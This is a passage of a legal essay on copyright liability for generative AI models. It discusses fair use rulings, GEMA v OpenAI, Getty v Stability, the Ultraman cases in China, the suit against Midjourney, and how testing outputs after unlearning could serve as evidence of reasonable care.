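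Under fair use, a model's outputs can also bear on whether the earlier copying was lawful. Anthropic used software to filter its model's outputs before they reached users, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. If the outputs had infringed, Alsup wrote, "Authors would have a different case". Clean outputs can therefore help to show that the training copies were lawful. It is less clear how much they help when the developer starts unlearning late. The developer in this example began only after two letters arrived, and a court could judge the months before that separately.

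Outputs that pass a copying test do not always make the training lawful. Ross Intelligence's search tool answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Users did not receive the Thomson Reuters summaries that Ross had used in training, so the tool's outputs would easily have passed a comparison with the original material in those summaries. A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled in September 2026 that the training was not fair use, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. The court distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, so an image generator might fare better.

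### Whether the model is itself a copy

Utsunomiya and colleagues also argue that a model's parameters can be a copy of a work, because US law counts any stable object from which a machine can reproduce the work. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption of perfect unlearning. If the generator answers every prompt as though it had never seen *The Night Ferry*, prompting can't recover the picture, and anyone looking for it would have to examine the parameters or train them further. The argument is stronger against a developer who only adds a filter, because a filter leaves the parameters unchanged.

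Two European courts reached different results on this question within a week. In the later case, decided in Munich on November 11, 2025, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT repeated large parts of nine well-known German song lyrics in response to simple requests. The court found that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and held that memorising them this way is itself reproduction (Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). It also found that the German exception for text and data mining covered neither the memorised lyrics nor the outputs (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, but lost a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to their authors (Taylor Wessing's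 *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)).

In the London case, Getty Images accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on its photographs, but dropped that claim at trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs, after Stability had blocked the prompts at issue. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, this left secondary infringement, which includes importing an article that one has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model which does not store or reproduce any of the works is not an infringing copy, even if somebody copied them to train it.

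The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA had shown that the model reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. In Getty's case, Smith found that the model stored none of the photographs, and Getty argued that an infringing copy need not contain a copy at all. An English judge might well decide differently about a model that reproduces lyrics. The US Copyright Office took a position between the two in its May 2025 report on training, making the status of the parameters depend on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression.

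Both losing sides appealed. OpenAI did so in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and its appeal was still open on July 31, 2026 (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). That day, the same court issued a judgment forbidding Suno to reproduce six songs or train on them without permission. That judgment was not final either. In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The case has since gone to the Court of Appeal (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026).

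If the Munich court's reasoning stands, passing a test of outputs will not be enough in Germany. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure there. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that compliance may require a combination of internal guidelines, output filters, licences and retraining. A generator that passes the badger's test only because of its filter could still violate such an order. The developer would need separate evidence that the generator no longer stores the badger, such as a check on how quickly it relearns him.

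### Lawful imitation as market harm

The fox on a bicycle is probably lawful, but it could still weaken the developer's fair use defence. Courts weigh four factors, including how the use affects the market for the original. A near-copy of *The Night Ferry* clearly affects that market, since someone might download it instead of buying a print. The fox does not replace any particular picture, but someone might generate it instead of commissioning an artist.

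In its pre-publication report *Generative AI Training* (May 2025), the US Copyright Office argued that market dilution should count as harm. It reasoned that generators work so fast and on such a scale that they may dilute the market for works like those in their training data. The Office thought that imitating a creator's style could harm the creator's market even when no output is substantially similar to a specific work. It acknowledged that this theory was new to the courts.

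Chhabria made a similar argument in *Kadrey* a few weeks later. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Their claim that Llama would reproduce the books failed because even prompts designed to extract memorised text produced no more than about fifty words from any of them. Chhabria thought the authors had a potentially winning argument that Meta's product would "flood the market with similar works". But they had hardly developed it and had no useful evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta. He expected the argument to be stronger for typical romance and spy novels than for some other books.

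A success criterion based on substantial similarity cannot detect this harm. The developer's retention tests might even help the other side, because they document how well the unlearned generator still makes lawful pictures. If it can produce large numbers of appealing animal pictures in ink and watercolour, the illustrator's lawyer may want to show them to the jury as evidence of the harm.

Alsup rejected the dilution argument in *Bartz*, two days before Chhabria's ruling. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright is meant to encourage new works, not to shield authors from that sort of competition. If lawful imitation counts against fair use, the illustrator also gains some control over pictures that she could not object to directly.

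Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. His reading also fits the statute better, because the fourth factor refers to the effect of the use on the market and does not require that each competing work infringe. The illustrator would still have difficulty proving that the developer harmed her market by copying *her* pictures, since she might lose just as many commissions to a generator trained only on other people's watercolours. Other judges are free to follow either ruling, since neither binds them.

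The developer's separate promise about her style has some legal value because of dilution. If the panel's ratings show that the developer has kept the promise, customers have less reason to use the generator as a substitute for her, and the developer could offer the ratings as evidence about the market.

### Standards for outputs in orders and agreements

The clearest court-ordered standard for a generator comes from the Guangzhou Internet Court in China, which ruled in February 2024 against the operator of a website that generated pictures of Ultraman, the Japanese television superhero. The site ran on another company's model. The operator had blocked the word "Ultraman", but entering "Tiga", the name of one version of the character, still produced infringing pictures. The court ordered the operator to take further measures, such as keyword filtering, until users who entered Ultraman-related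 prompts in the normal way could not generate pictures substantially similar to the works in the case. It awarded 10,000 yuan in damages but refused to order the deletion of Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

The order specifies most of a success criterion, including the reference works, the legal test and the relevant prompts. The example of Tiga shows that blocking one name is not enough. "Normal" use presumably excludes sustained attempts to defeat the filter. But the order does not explain how to verify that users "cannot" generate such pictures, and a sample containing none can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

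A second Ultraman case involved a platform in Hangzhou where users uploaded pictures of the character, trained small add-on models and shared those models. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping users infringe, and a higher court upheld the ruling in December 2024. The decision depended on the platform's duty of care, assessed by factors including how famous Ultraman was, how the platform made money and what it could have done to prevent infringement. A record of careful testing would be directly relevant to such a duty.

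In the United States, music publishers sued Anthropic because its chatbot, Claude, reproduced their song lyrics. Under an agreement that the two sides negotiated and Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025, Anthropic keeps its existing guardrails against reproducing the lyrics and applies similar ones to new models. If the publishers find that the guardrails have failed, they can notify Anthropic, which has to investigate and tell them how it will respond. The agreement does not set a maximum failure rate, but it provides a way to deal with failures that no advance test would find. The developer could offer the studio something similar. The agreement left open the dispute over using the lyrics for training, and in March 2025 Lee refused the publishers a preliminary injunction against that use.

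A case about Google's Gemini may lead to a European standard. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, complained that the chatbot had reused its articles. Szpunar advised the Court of Justice on the case in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 3, 2026). According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), he would find that a chatbot makes an article available to the public if the article's form of expression is "systematically recognisable" in answers to related queries, so much so that users don't need to open the original.

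The word "systematically" suggests that this standard allows a failure rate above zero, which is probably more realistic than the Guangzhou order. At the hearing, Google's lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems cannot completely rule out reproducing existing text, Hong reported for Courthouse News. But Szpunar's test concerns chatbots that look up articles while they answer, and a special right of press publishers. It would not necessarily apply to a cartoon badger, and the Court need not follow it. Szpunar also considers the questions about training hypothetical and would have the Court leave them unanswered. If it does, the dispute in *GEMA* over memorised works would have to wait for another case.

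### Artists and studios against image generators

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the pending American case most like the illustrator's. Several artists, including Kelly McKernan, sued Stability, Midjourney and another company in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint, but in August 2024 he allowed revised copyright claims to proceed. The artists allege that Stable Diffusion contains their works in compressed form and that Stability induces others to infringe by distributing it. They can pursue this theory without matching an output to a particular painting, so passing an output test would not defeat the claim, though the artists still have to prove that the model contains their works. The court has planned a trial for April 2027.

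The film studios' case against Midjourney is more directly about outputs. Besides damages, the studios want an injunction that would stop the company from offering its image and video services without suitable measures to prevent infringement. They note in their complaint that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity. They do not define "suitable", so if they win, somebody will have to decide which prompts to test, how closely a picture may resemble Darth Vader and how many failures to tolerate.

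Midjourney has tried to use the studios' own conduct to support its fair use defence. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company wants the studios to disclose whether they train AI models on other people's works, since doing so would suggest that the industry considers the practice fair. A judge refused the request in June 2026, and Midjourney asked for a review.

The two sides also disagree about liability for what users do. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited this secondary liability for internet providers in *Cox v. Sony*. Roughly, a provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, not just know that customers infringe. In July Midjourney cited the ruling in asking the trial court to reject the studios' claim of contributory infringement. According to Law360, the studios responded that Midjourney misreads the decision and that it still allows claims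 against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Judge Kronstadt had not decided the motion when PayAuthors reported on it in October.

Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios can argue that it infringes directly, both by training on their films and by producing the pictures itself. A user types the prompt, but Midjourney's computers make the picture of Darth Vader. In *GEMA*, the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics its model produced in response to simple requests.

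### Publicity and trademark rights

Some claims do not require a copied work. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency had permission to use a song, but Bette Midler declined to sing it, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit allowed Midler to sue because California law protects a well-known singer's distinctive voice from this kind of commercial imitation. Portraits and cloned voices can lead to the same kind of claim, whether or not they resemble an earlier photograph or recording.

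Trademark law is more likely to help the illustrator, particularly if the developer advertises the generator with her name. In *Andersen*, Midjourney's chief executive had published a list of thousands of artists whose styles the generator could supposedly imitate. Orrick allowed two claims to proceed, one that the list implied the artists' endorsement and another about trade dress, the look by which buyers recognise where a product comes from. The artists still have to prove both claims, but neither requires substantial similarity to a particular picture.

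Getty's only success in London was a limited trademark win, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes put its watermarks on generated pictures. Smith refused Stability permission to appeal on that point, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Later versions screen images to reduce the number with watermarks, Mills & Reeve notes. Watermarks are much easier to test for than style, and developers should test for them separately.

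### A documented pass as evidence of reasonable care

Reasonable care is not a defence to direct copyright infringement in the United States, so the developer can be liable if its generator draws the badger after passing the test. But care can affect the damages. A court may award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that fixed its criterion in advance, had independent lawyers review the pictures and corrected the problems they found would have a good argument that it did not act wilfully.

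The same record could help a developer defend against a claim of contributory infringement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the US Supreme Court treated the companies' failure to develop filters as further evidence that they wanted users to infringe, though it said this failure would not have been enough by itself. After *Cox*, intention is likely to matter even more. A working filter and an honest test are evidence that the developer did not want users to infringe, but an advertisement inviting them to draw their favourite cartoon characters would greatly weaken that evidence.

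German courts can order someone to stop infringing without finding fault, but award damages only for intentional or negligent infringement. There, too, passing the test could affect how much the developer pays more than whether it has to change the generator. In a Chinese court that asks what a service could reasonably have prevented, passing might also affect liability for damages.

The documents can also hurt the developer, because they prove that it knew about the badger. The studio's lawyers may obtain records of the failed attempts as well as the successful one. If the developer found forty infringing outputs and released the generator anyway, those records would be good evidence of wilfulness.

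No court has adopted a sampling criterion like the one for the badger, so it is uncertain how much weight a judge would give a pass. *Kadrey* is somewhat encouraging because Chhabria relied on attempts to extract the authors' books from Llama. The fifty-word result was persuasive partly because the prompts were designed to make the model fail. The developer could therefore let the studio's expert write some of the prompts before announcing a pass. If the generator still draws no badgers, the studio will find the result much harder to dismiss.
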